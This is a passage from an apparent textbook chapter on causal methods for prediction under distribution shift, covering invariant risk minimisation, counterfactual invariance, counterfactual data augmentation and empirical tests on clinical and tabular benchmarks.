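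Tsai and colleagues use either several training environments, as in this comparison, or a concept variable. They fit the function with a flexible two-stage nonlinear regression and report that this approach outperformed methods that recover the hidden variable.

Later methods still rely on strong assumptions. Reddy and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Prashant and colleagues that trains a separate model for each value of the hidden confounder. The method requires discrete proxies and training data that include every confounder value found in the new environment.

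## How are these methods applied to text and images?

The methods described so far start from a table of variables such as dose, blood pressure and smoking. A photograph has hundreds of thousands of pixels, and no single pixel corresponds to a node in a causal graph.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most cows in the training photographs stand on green pasture and most camels stand in deserts, so the network learns to recognise the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. The developer has to learn a stable function of all the pixels, or train on data in which animal and background are unrelated. Dropping certain pixel positions from every photograph would not help, because the same position shows the animal in one photograph and the background in another.

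### Learning a stable representation

A *representation*, Φ, is a function that turns the raw input into one or more numbers. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) looks for a representation on which the same predictor is optimal in every training environment. With squared error, the average of T at a given value of Φ must be the same in every environment where that value occurs. This condition is weaker than stability, because the spread of T around the average may still differ between environments.

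A representation can succeed where a search over subsets of features fails. In the linear screening example, no subset that contains medication or blood pressure is stable, but the combination Y − C is. If the training data come from two hospitals with prescribing policies w = 1 and w = 2, the linear version of IRM returns (2/3)(Y − C).

Counterfactual Normalization gives the same predictor. IRM finds it without a graph or an estimate of the drug's effect, though it needs diagnoses from both hospitals. An ordinary regression on the pooled records has a lower average training error (0.58 versus 0.67), but its error rises to 1.48 at w = −3.

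For images, Arjovsky and colleagues train a neural network f to minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ × (slope of R_e(s·f) at s = 1)² ].

Here, R_e is the average error in environment e, and s is a number that multiplies all the predictions. The slope is zero if making every prediction slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the error in that environment. The weight λ sets how heavily training penalizes a nonzero slope, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

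One test of the method uses images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a model that uses only the shape can be right at most 75 per cent of the time. Each digit is also coloured red or green, and the colour matches the label in 80 per cent of images in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other and 10 per cent in the test environment.

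| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary network on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The ordinary network relies mostly on colour. IRM removes most but not all of this dependence, since its accuracy still falls when the colours change.

Two environments were enough here, but the theoretical guarantee requires many more. For a representation of rank r computed from d inputs, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that stability in about d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments implies stability in all the environments they allow. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) notes that this result applies only if the representation and the predictor are both linear.

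### When the search finds the wrong representation

With too few environments, IRM can select an unstable predictor even when data is unlimited. In the confounded screening example, where smoking also affects blood pressure directly, the stable predictor (Y − C)/2 has an error of 1.5. But in the hospitals with w = 1 and w = 2, the predictor 0.59(Y − C) + 0.33C also satisfies the IRM condition and has errors of 1.07 and 0.74, so IRM selects it instead. At w = −3 its error is 4.63, more than twice the error from predicting the average for everyone. A third hospital with a different policy would rule this predictor out.

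In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove a general version for classification. In their model, the input mixes stable features with d_e unstable ones, whose relationship to the label differs between environments. If the mixing is linear, IRM is guaranteed to find the best stable predictor only if there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some combination of unstable features looks stable and lowers the training error.

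For example, suppose two background features, each with a variance of 1, average 2 and 1 for cows in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for camels. Their sum averages 3 for cows in both environments, so it looks stable, and it classifies 98 per cent of the photographs correctly. A truly stable feature that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, with the same variance, classifies 84 per cent correctly. If a new environment swaps the backgrounds of cows and camels, the sum classifies only 2 per cent correctly.

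When stable and unstable features are mixed nonlinearly, even many environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only stable features on inputs that resemble the training data and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on all others. With many unstable features, its IRM penalty is close to zero, yet it fails in sufficiently different environments. The proof shows that the IRM objective cannot rule out such a classifier, but not that training would usually produce one. In the coloured-digit test, IRM did far better than ordinary training.

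Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a different problem, which lies in the penalty. They reduced the coloured digits to two yes/no features, shape and colour. In their example, shape disagrees with the label in 10 per cent of cases everywhere. Colour disagrees in 20 and 25 per cent of cases in the two training environments and in 90 per cent in the new one. The table gives half the mean squared error, with labels of −1 and 1:

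| Predictor | First training environment | Second training environment | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, full condition | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, rescaling condition only | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The full condition requires the average label at each value of the prediction to match across environments. The practical penalty uses a single equation per environment, which tests only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. In this example, the predictor in the last row gives some images a score of 0.29. The average label of those images is 0.38 in the first training environment and 0.50 in the second, so the predictor is not stable, but the penalty misses this because the predictor's mistakes at different scores cancel. Kamath and colleagues show that this can happen even with infinitely many training environments. All three predictors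 in the example classify the same 90 per cent of cases correctly, so the harm is to their confidence, not their accuracy.

Later methods change the penalty. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues proposed penalising differences in average error between environments. In the confounded screening example, this would expose the bad predictor, whose errors in the two environments are 1.07 and 0.74, but not the sum of the two background features, which is equally accurate in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their negative results to this method and several others. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) adapts IRM to learning without labels.

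### Predictions that ignore an attribute

IRM compares environments to discover what is unstable. Sometimes the developer already knows, for instance that a model should not react to the genre of a film when it predicts a reviewer's rating. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this into a definition. Let X be a text, Z an attribute such as genre, and X(z) the text that would have existed if the attribute had been z. A predictor f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

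f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′. This method can use data from a single environment, but the training records must include Z or a proxy for it.

Nobody observes the same review written about two different genres, so developers cannot check the definition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive independence conditions that every counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy. These conditions depend on whether the text causes the label T or the label causes the text, and on why Z and T are associated:

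| Causal direction | Why Z and T are associated | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding or selection | f(X) independent of Z given T |
| Text causes label | Confounding | f(X) independent of Z |
| Text causes label | Selection | f(X) independent of Z given T |

The path rules explain the difference. Let X° be the part of the text that Z does not affect, which is the only part an invariant predictor can use. When a reviewer's opinion causes the text, and an unrecorded U affects both genre and opinion, the path is

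Z ← U → T → X°.

The prediction is therefore related to genre through T, and conditioning on T closes the path. Suppose 80 per cent of romantic comedy reviews are positive but only 40 per cent of horror film reviews are. A perfect predictor would give the two genres different shares of positive predictions. In a sample with equal numbers of reviews from each genre, forcing the shares to be equal would make at least 20 per cent of the predictions wrong.

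Now suppose T is whether readers mark a product review as helpful, and Z is whether the review is positive or negative. Readers decide after reading, so the text causes the label. If books attract both positive reviews and generous readers, the type of product is a confounder, and the path is

Z ← U → T ← X°.

T is a collider here, so the path is closed until one conditions on T. Suppose that half of all positive reviews and half of all negative ones are clearly written, and that readers mark these shares as helpful:

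| | Clear | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review | 90% | 50% |
| Negative review | 50% | 10% |

Clarity is unrelated to sentiment overall, but among reviews marked helpful, 64 per cent of positive ones and 83 per cent of negative ones are clear. A penalty on dependence given T would discourage the model from using clarity, the feature it should use.

The third case in the table has the path X° → T → S ← Z, where S marks inclusion in the data. Selection opens this path, and conditioning on T closes it. The condition for this case also requires that Z not help predict T through any other part of the text.

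### Training with the right penalty

Veitch and colleagues train models with a penalty on the distance between the distributions of predictions at different values of Z. The conditional version computes this distance separately for each label. They tested both penalties on BERT, a language model that they trained further to classify texts.

In one test, the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews carried a random marker Z that was associated with the review score. The score causes the text in this case, so the conditional penalty is the right one. Switching the marker changed the predicted label in 1.4 per cent of reviews under the conditional penalty, compared with at least 2.8 per cent under the unconditional penalty. Models that became insensitive to the marker under the unconditional penalty also lost much of their accuracy.

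They also used real review text in two tasks, one for each causal direction, and strengthened or reversed the association between sentiment and the label. Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the association changed, dropping below chance in the helpfulness task. The penalty that matched the task's causal direction made accuracy more stable but slightly reduced it under the training conditions. When the label caused the text, predictions were more sensitive to swapped adjectives with the unconditional penalty than with no penalty.

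Satisfying the condition does not prove that a predictor is invariant. If changing the genre raised the scores of half the reviews and lowered the others to match, the distribution of scores could stay the same even though every prediction changed. Invariance can also remove useful information. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which are more helpful, but a predictor invariant to sentiment cannot use the extra detail. Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor has the lowest worst-case error if Z carries no such information, only the association between Z and T shifts, and a few further conditions hold.

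Researchers sometimes disagree about whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image. In a dialogue at the end of their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues suggest that most image labels are effects of the pixels, because people look at a picture and then label it. Chaibub Neto (2020), in *Causality-aware counterfactual confounding adjustment for feature representations learned by deep models*, instead treats the animal as the cause of the pixels. The direction depends on what T stands for. If T is an annotator's opinion of an X-ray, the image causes T. If T is the result of a biopsy on the same patient, the tumour causes both the result and the image, and T behaves more like a cause.

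The same question arises for a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers use its scores to train a language model. People judge an answer after reading it, so the text causes the label. Suppose the developer wants the score to ignore length. If length and preference are associated only through a confounder, the score should be independent of length overall.

But longer answers may be better because they explain more, in which case the penalty removes a real reason to prefer them. It also removes too much if careful writers tend to write longer and more accurate answers. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since their conditions assume that the part of the text unaffected by Z is also statistically independent of Z.

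### Adjusting the features a network has learned

Another approach is to subtract the unwanted attribute's effect, as Counterfactual Normalization does with the effect of medication. Subtracting the effect of a green background from every pixel would require a model of how photographs arise. Chaibub Neto applies the subtraction to features that a network has already learned:

1. Train a network in the usual way and record the values in its last hidden layer for every image.
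2. In the training data, regress each of these features X_j on the label and the confounder C: X_j = a_j + g_j·T + b_j·C + residual.
3. Replace each feature with X_j − b_j·C.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the adjusted features.

A new image goes through the same network, and the developer subtracts b_j·C from its features too.

Chaibub Neto tested the method on coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 98 per cent of the training images. He used six test sets, one with the same match and five with progressively weaker ones, and repeated the experiment 100 times with new colourings. The unadjusted network became less accurate as the match weakened, while accuracy was high with the adjusted features on every test set. On the test set with the same match as the training images, the adjustment lowered accuracy because the model could no longer use colour.

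He also compared the method with balancing, which removes the association between colour and label from the training data by using fewer images with the common colours and adding rotated copies of those with the rare ones. Balancing helped, but its accuracy fell much more under strong shifts than accuracy with the adjusted features, because the features of the new images still contained their colour.

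Chaibub Neto argues that a linear adjustment works even for a deep network because the network's final layer is a logistic regression, so training produces features with a linear relationship to the label. But this does not guarantee that colour adds the same amount to a feature for both labels. A hidden unit might respond to red only when the digit is a 7, and subtracting an average effect would then leave some of colour's effect in the feature.

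He therefore recommends checking whether the final predictions are independent of the confounder given the label, which is the condition Veitch and colleagues derive for labels that cause the input. In the coloured-digit test, the correlation between prediction and colour, after accounting for the label, was close to zero with the adjustment and far from zero without it. Correlation can miss nonlinear dependence, so a value near zero does not establish full independence.

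### Rewriting the training text

A developer can also produce the missing counterfactuals and train an ordinary model on them. Feder, Wald and colleagues did this for clinical notes in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (2023). Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to particular caregivers, so a model can learn to predict the diagnosis T from the caregiver's writing style. That relationship no longer holds at another hospital with different caregivers.

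Their method, CATO, estimates the note that each patient would have had from other caregivers. If x_i(c) is patient i's note in the style of caregiver c, the model minimises the average error over all N patients and K caregivers:

(1/NK) × Σ_i Σ_c error(f(x_i(c)), T_i).

In these data, every caregiver has written about every patient, so style no longer helps predict the diagnosis. If the rewritten notes are correct and only the relationship between caregiver and diagnosis can change, the best classifier for these data also has the lowest possible worst-case error.

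A simpler way to remove the association is to give more weight to rare combinations of caregiver and diagnosis, but this can require far more data. In Chaibub Neto's coloured digits, the 2 per cent of images with the rare colours would each have a weight of 25 and together make up half the total weight. Feder and colleagues show that good counterfactuals can avoid the need for so much extra data.

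The rewriting depends on an ignorability assumption. Among patients with the same auxiliary data M, such as medications and laboratory results, the note a caregiver would write must be unrelated to which caregiver the patient actually had. Feder and colleagues give the example of a caregiver who mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records it. A model that imitates this caregiver's notes might invent blood pressure values for other patients. Giving the model each patient's real measurements reduces this risk.

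CATO has two versions. One asks a language model to rewrite a text in the style of examples that have the desired attribute and similar auxiliary data. The other works with *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, and uses the method of *difference-in-differences*:

x_i(c) = x_i,pre + (x_j − x_j,pre).

Here, x_i,pre is an earlier note about patient i. Patient j has similar auxiliary data, including the same diagnosis and the same earlier caregiver, but caregiver c wrote patient j's later note, x_j. The method adds the change in patient j's notes to patient i's earlier note. This relies on the *parallel-trends* assumption that both patients' notes would have changed in the same way under caregiver c. If patient j got worse while patient i recovered, the estimated note would partly describe patient j's illness.

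Feder and colleagues trained models on MIMIC-III, a large collection of hospital records, and tested them on notes from another hospital dataset. In predicting clinical conditions, the difference-in-differences version raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8 over a model trained on the original notes. It also outperformed reweighting, IRM and a penalty on dependence between style and prediction. Simply asking a language model for more examples gave a smaller improvement than any of these methods.

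They tested the rewriting version on restaurant reviews, where the task was to predict the overall rating. In the second dataset, they selected reviews so that mentioning food was strongly associated with the rating in training but not in testing. The accuracies were:

| Training data | Original dataset | Dataset with added association |
|---|---|---|
| Original reviews | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighted reviews | 0.84 | 0.68 |
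| Extra generated reviews without matching | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| CATO | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Without matching, generated text lowered accuracy in both datasets, while matched rewriting recovered about half of the accuracy lost to the added association. Earlier results were also mixed. Veitch and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Huang, Liu and Bowman found that counterfactually augmented training data for a language inference task did not improve generalisation.

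### Rewrites that change too much

A rewritten text keeps its original label, so it is useful only if the rewriting leaves the evidence for that label intact. Feder and colleagues tested imperfect counterfactuals in a simulation where the generator moved the unwanted feature only part of the way to its new value. Under strong associations, augmentation did better than reweighting even when the generator moved the feature only 20 per cent of the way on average. The experiment does not show what happens when the generator also changes the stable part.

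In the linear screening example, suppose a developer copies each record from the training hospital several times, gives each copy a random dose and adjusts the fall in blood pressure by one unit for each unit change in dose, which is the drug's true effect. An ordinary regression on these copies returns the counterfactual predictor, (2/3)(Y − C), because the random doses contain no information about smoking.

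A generator that learned what patients on each dose typically look like would add 1.4 units instead, because patients on high doses in that hospital are also sicker. It would change the signs of illness along with the dose but leave the diagnosis unchanged. The regression would then rely on Y − 1.4C, the same unstable residual that linear residualisation produces.

Feder and colleagues suggest checking a generator by comparing its output with real texts that have the desired attribute. The result depends on the comparison group. At a dose of 4, real patients in the training hospital have an average fall of 5.6 units. The faulty generator reproduces this average and, with normal noise, the whole distribution. The correct generator gives an average of 4, so it would fail the test.

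Comparing only patients with the same degree of illness reverses which generator looks better. Among patients with T = 0, the real average at a dose of 4 is 4 units. The correct generator also gives 4, while the faulty one gives 5.6. If smoking also affected blood pressure directly, matching patients on illness would no longer be enough.

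## Do stable predictors do better on real data?

The clearest success for a stable predictor on real data involves a shift that the researchers created. Ordinary models that use all the features have usually done as well or better when the differences between hospitals, states or social groups arose naturally. But the largest comparison tested predictors that use only likely causes of T, and these predictors are just one kind of stable predictor.

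### A sepsis model trained on biased records

In 2018, Subbaswamy and Saria tested Counterfactual Normalization on records from their institution's hospital. The target T was sepsis, a deadly response to infection that is linked to a blood disorder. Of the 27,633 patients, 388 had sepsis. Sepsis changes the INR, a measure of how readily blood clots. So do five treatments, such as anticoagulants and plasma transfusions, and seven other conditions, such as chronic liver disease.

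They created the shift by removing patients. First they set aside a third of the records as an unbiased test set. From the rest, they discarded 90% of the patients who received a treatment and did not have sepsis, much like the local clinic in the screening example. They trained the models on two-thirds of the remaining records and kept the last third as a biased test set. They repeated this procedure 100 times.

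The selection raised the rate of sepsis from 1.4 to 2 per cent. These rates imply that about a third of the patients without sepsis had received a treatment, and that the selection cut this share to about 5 per cent. Treatment therefore predicted sepsis much more strongly in the training data than in the hospital as a whole.

Because so few patients had sepsis, the most informative measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (*AUPRC*). *Precision* is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and *recall* is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Lowering the threshold for an alarm raises recall but usually lowers precision, and the AUPRC averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores the disease rate, here 0.02 or less. The AUROC can be high even when most alarms are false. For example, if 1.4 per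 cent of patients have sepsis and a model flags 80 per cent of them and 5 per cent of the others, more than four in five alarms are false.

| Inputs | AUPRC, biased data | AUPRC, unbiased data | AUROC, biased data | AUROC, unbiased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed INR, treatments, conditions, age (baseline) | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Adjusted INR, conditions, age (counterfactual) | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
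| Adjusted and observed INR, conditions, age | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The counterfactual model did worse than the baseline on biased data and better on unbiased data, as the theory predicts. The third model did no better than the baseline, probably because it could infer the effect of treatment by comparing the two INR values.

Some of the fall in AUPRC comes from the lower sepsis rate rather than from treatment. When a disease becomes rarer, precision drops even if the model flags the same shares of sick and healthy patients. If the sepsis rate falls from 2 to 1.4 per cent, a precision of 0.38 drops to 0.30 and one of 0.45 drops to 0.36. AUPRC averages many precisions, so this comparison is rough, but the lower sepsis rate could explain all of the counterfactual model's loss and less than half of the baseline's.

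The experiment shows that the method can work on real patients when its assumptions about the shift are correct. Subbaswamy and Saria chose a selection rule that depends only on treatment and sepsis, so the equation for INR stays the same. They tested only one strength of selection, all the patients came from one institution, and the 100 repetitions reused the same 388 cases.

The researchers also gave the counterfactual model medical knowledge that the baseline did not have. Because there were few sepsis cases and the data were biased, they used priors that put the effect of each treatment and condition close to 1 or −1 on a normalised INR scale, so the adjustment depends partly on effects they assumed. They did not report a model that used only age and the conditions, so we don't know how much the adjusted INR contributed.

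### Bicycle rentals in a new season

The 2019 test of graph surgery used a natural shift between seasons. Subbaswamy and colleagues predicted hourly bicycle rentals from temperature, "feels like" temperature, humidity and wind speed, using 17,379 records from two years. Their target, T, was the square root of the number of rentals. In each year, they trained on three seasons and tested on the fourth, which gave eight tests.

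They assumed a graph in which unrecorded factors, such as the time of year, affect both the weather and rentals, and in which the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind change with the season. No conditioning set is stable under this graph, but an interventional distribution is identifiable. The resulting predictor averages over the temperatures that occurred in the training seasons at similar humidity and wind speed, rather than using the actual temperature directly.

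The table gives the mean squared errors. The subset search is the method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues.

| Test season | Ordinary regression | Anchor regression | Subset search | Graph surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
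| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and clearly the highest in two. Its average error was 34.7, compared with 33.9 for ordinary regression and 33.5 for anchor regression. Its highest error, 54.8, was also the highest in the table, which is disappointing for a method meant to protect against bad cases.

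Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that surgery tended to beat ordinary regression in seasons 3 and 4, when ordinary regression did badly. Surgery did better in three of the four tests from those seasons. The exception was season 3 of the second year, when ordinary regression had its largest error and surgery had an even larger one.

They also argue that the subset search's poor results support their graph, which implies that no stable subset exists. But a search can fail because its statistical tests are unreliable or because three training seasons are too few. Nobody knows the true graph, so surgery's two bad results could come from a wrong graph, from the linear equations used to fit it or from shifts too small to justify the method. Eight tests from two years of weather are too little data to tell these explanations apart.

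### Causes against all features in 16 tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024) ran a much larger test in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, comparing predictors on 16 yes/no tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Most of the tasks came from TableShift, a collection of tabular datasets for studying shifts. Each dataset divides naturally into environments. For the main results, they trained about 42,000 models, tuning each method on data from the training environments and then testing it on a new environment.

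For every task, they sorted the features by hand, using published research, information from government institutions and advice from a medical practitioner. They defined three groups:

- **Causal** features almost certainly affect T, and it is hard to argue that T affects them.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones, as well as features that affect T but may also be affected by it and features that plausibly affect it.
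- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of T, and it is hard to argue that they cause it.

One task was to predict whether a person had been diagnosed with diabetes, with racial groups as the environments. The causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can lead to weight gain, so the strict rule of using only clearly causal features leaves the model without any information about body weight. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal.

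The sizes of the groups vary widely between tasks:

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Food stamps | 28 | 25 | 12 |
| Sepsis | 40 | 39 | 5 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

Up to statistical error, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new one, and models with arguably causal features did better than those with only strictly causal ones. In seven tasks, the models with only strictly causal features did little more than predict the more common answer for everyone.

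A stable model might still lose less accuracy in a new environment. Nastl and Hardt measured this with the *shift gap*, the difference between a model's accuracy in the new environment and in the training environments. In seven tasks, models with all the features lost significantly less accuracy than models with only the causal features. Models with only the causal features lost less in just one task, hospital mortality, where the model predicted the same outcome for everyone. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the shift gap of models with all the features was indistinguishable from that of models with the arguably causal features.

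The size of the advantage also varied. In the diabetes task, all the plotted accuracies in the new environment are within about one percentage point of each other, including the accuracy of a predictor that always gives the same answer. In the income task, they range from about 60 to 80 per cent.

### How robust is the result?

The classification of features is the obvious weak point, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check it. They removed one feature at a time from the causal group and added one at a time to the arguably causal group. They also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task. Almost none of these subsets significantly outperformed the full set in a new environment.

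These checks make it unlikely that a single mislabelled feature produced the result. They are less informative about several labelling mistakes at once, because 500 random subsets are a tiny fraction of the roughly one trillion possible when a task has 40 features.

The only exceptions came from ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer a question correctly. All the subsets that did better than the full set lacked the feature for the skill being tested, such as rounding. This is surprising, because the skill clearly affects whether a student gets the answer right, and Nastl and Hardt don't explain it. Students in different environments may have practised different skills, which would make the feature a cause of T whose effect varies across environments.

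Nastl and Hardt also tested methods that look for stable relationships. They ran invariant risk minimisation and four related methods on the eight tasks that had at least two large training environments, which these methods need. None of the five improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where they applied it. The PC algorithm, which infers a graph from independences in the data, found causes in four of 14 tasks. In one of the four, it listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly an effect.

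### Does it refute the theory?

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings don't contradict the theory, because its assumptions are unlikely to hold in these datasets. The guarantee for a predictor based on causes holds only if all the direct causes of T are recorded and their effects on T are the same in every environment, and even then it covers only the worst case.

The shifts may have been too mild. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, causal features gave the best accuracy only after a strong shift. They also note that discarding features can't help if the environments differ only in how common each combination of features is. In that case p(T | all features) is the same everywhere, so the full set is already stable and the best model for one environment is the best for the others.

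Missing causes are another likely problem. A survey doesn't record everything that leads to diabetes, and the strict rule removes some of the causes it does record. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that unrecorded variables may also confound the remaining features. T. Reddy and colleagues attribute the result to shifts in such hidden confounders.

The effect of a cause may also vary across environments. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved students' results in Tennessee but helped much less in California. They note that social scientists generally don't expect causal relationships to be universal.

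The causal groups also exclude effects of T, some of which can belong to the stable blanket. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, these features alone did no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment. Yet adding them to the causes improved accuracy in the new environment in all five. This result is evidence against using only causes, but it is compatible with using a larger stable set.

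Nastl and Hardt did not test the stable blanket, Counterfactual Normalization or graph surgery, which need a causal graph for each task. They suggest that causal methods may be more useful for predicting death from pneumonia outside the hospital and for predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical record system. In the pneumonia case, the policy that protected asthmatics in the training data would no longer apply, a much stronger shift than in most of the benchmark tasks. They argue that researchers who favour causal methods should now provide real benchmarks on which these methods succeed.

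Kostin and colleagues give two reasons why ordinary training often does better on realistic benchmarks. It's usually impossible to tell from the training environments which features are stable, and even a truly stable set of features may predict poorly in a particular new environment.

The skin-cancer example illustrates the first reason. If the training populations differ only in the first cause of the disease, invariant causal prediction returns that cause alone. In the new population, where the second cause is also higher by t, a model based on the first cause has an error of 2 + t², while the model with all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9. The method has correctly identified a cause, but predicting from that cause alone is less accurate at every t than using all four features.

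### Evaluations in intensive care

Intensive care data have stronger natural shifts. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) used records of 400,000 patients from nine databases in the United States, Europe and China to predict circulatory failure within 8 hours, acute kidney injury within 48 hours, and future levels of two related substances in the blood.

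Their explanation of the shift closely resembles the screening example. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to severely ill patients, so the drugs are associated with higher mortality, but the strength of that association depends on treatment policy.

Londschien and colleagues used anchor regression and developed a nonlinear version, *anchor boosting*, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and uses the same penalty as anchor regression. The guarantees for linear anchor regression don't apply to anchor boosting. But outside the range of the training data, a tree's prediction stays constant, whereas a linear prediction can grow without limit.

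They reserved three databases for testing because these differed most from the rest. One has children's records from a Chinese hospital, another has records of Chinese patients with suspected infections, and the third has sparser records from hospitals around Chicago. The penalty improved predictions in new databases, particularly the most dissimilar ones. It also seemed to work when other variables affected the anchor, which the theory assumes they don't.

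This is some of the best evidence that causal ideas can help with natural shifts in clinical data. It also fits the argument that the 2024 shifts were too mild, since the gains were largest where the hospitals differed most. But it doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt's result, because anchor regression reduces the influence of unstable relationships without removing any features. Londschien and colleagues note that many other methods for handling new environments had provided little benefit over simple baselines on such data. Similarly, Reddy and colleagues note that on a medical dataset, ordinary training remained competitive with Eastwood and colleagues' method for adjusting how a model uses unstable features.

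*Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) makes a claim closer to a reversal. Its model, cDEEP, uses only the direct causes that a discovery procedure finds in the data. After training on patients aged 75 or younger, it reportedly predicted outcomes accurately for patients aged 76 or older. A second test split patients by whether they were admitted before or after 2014. These splits are easier to arrange than a test in a new hospital, but they leave many local practices unchanged. High accuracy for older patients would also not show that discarding the other variables helped, which requires a comparison with the version of cDEEP its developers trained on all the variables. The developers concede that non-causal variables may contain information that the direct causes don't.

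*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) focuses more on finding causes than on predicting accurately. A later revision applies its method, which learns short combinations of simple rules, to six TableShift datasets, using Nastl and Hardt's causal labels. As the researchers allowed more rules, the method tended to keep selecting features labelled as causes, while an ordinary version sometimes stopped finding new ones. A method can find causes and still predict worse than a model that uses all the features.

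### When a few labelled cases are available

A hospital that adopts a model often has some diagnosed patients of its own, and Londschien and colleagues distinguish three situations by how many it has. With very few, the hospital should use the outside model unchanged. With more, it should refit that model to its own patients. Once it has so many that outside records no longer help, it should train only on its own data. They cite earlier work by Burger and colleagues on intensive care data, in which quadrupling the outside data improved predictions about as much as doubling the hospital's own.

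In 2026, Kostin and colleagues asked how much causal knowledge adds in this situation. Their theory covers linear regression and starts with a list of candidate feature sets. If the developer knows the graph and which mechanisms shift, and there is no hidden confounding, the list needs only one stable set. In the skin-cancer example, a developer who is unsure whether the second symptom shifts would list two sets, one with the symptom and one without. A developer with no causal knowledge would list every subset. The list also always includes the full feature set, in case the shift is small.

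For each candidate, the developer fits a model to the plentiful training data. The n labelled cases from the new hospital are then divided into two halves, for two steps:

1. **Guard against bad transfers.** Fit an ordinary regression to the first half. Keep only the candidates whose predictions are close to those of this local model, with a tolerance of about d/n for d features. If none remain, use the local model.
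2. **Combine and refine.** Use the second half to form a weighted combination of the remaining candidates. Discard the candidates whose predictions differ too much from the combination, and repeat with those that are left. If a round discards nothing, use the combination. If it would discard every candidate, use the one closest to the combination.

The first step ensures that, even if all the candidates are bad, the final model's excess error is at most a constant times that of a regression fitted only to the new hospital's cases.

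The second step does better than picking the candidate with the lowest error on the labelled cases. With M candidates and n labelled cases, the general guarantee for picking one candidate allows an extra error of about √(log(M)/n), whereas a good combination of candidates reduces this to about log(M)/n. For 512 candidates and 100 labelled cases, these are 0.25 and 0.06, ignoring constants. The second figure can be smaller still, because its M includes only the candidates that survive the first step.

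The procedure can match the best candidate if that candidate is nearly as good as the best possible linear model and beats every other candidate by more than about log(M)/n. This assumes plenty of training data and at least roughly d·log(d) labelled cases. When there are only two candidates and the gap between them is below about 1/n, any method has a substantial chance of an excess error of at least an eighth of the gap. Kostin and colleagues leave open whether the log(M) factor is necessary with more than two candidates.

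Causal knowledge helps by shortening the list of candidates. Reducing their number, M, from 512 to two makes log(M) nine times smaller, so a gap one-ninth as large would be enough. With a large gap and a very good candidate, the number of labelled cases needed also stops depending on the accuracy the developer wants, and a number on the order of d·log(d) is enough. An ordinary regression needs about d/ε cases to come within ε of the best linear model, or about 1,000 with ten features and ε = 0.01.

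Large shifts make it easier to choose between the full model and the stable blanket. In the skin-cancer example, the full model's error is higher by 0.83 at t = 3 but only by 0.08 at t = 1.5, so telling the two models apart at the smaller shift takes about ten times as many labelled cases. A wrong choice at that shift also adds only about a tenth as much error.

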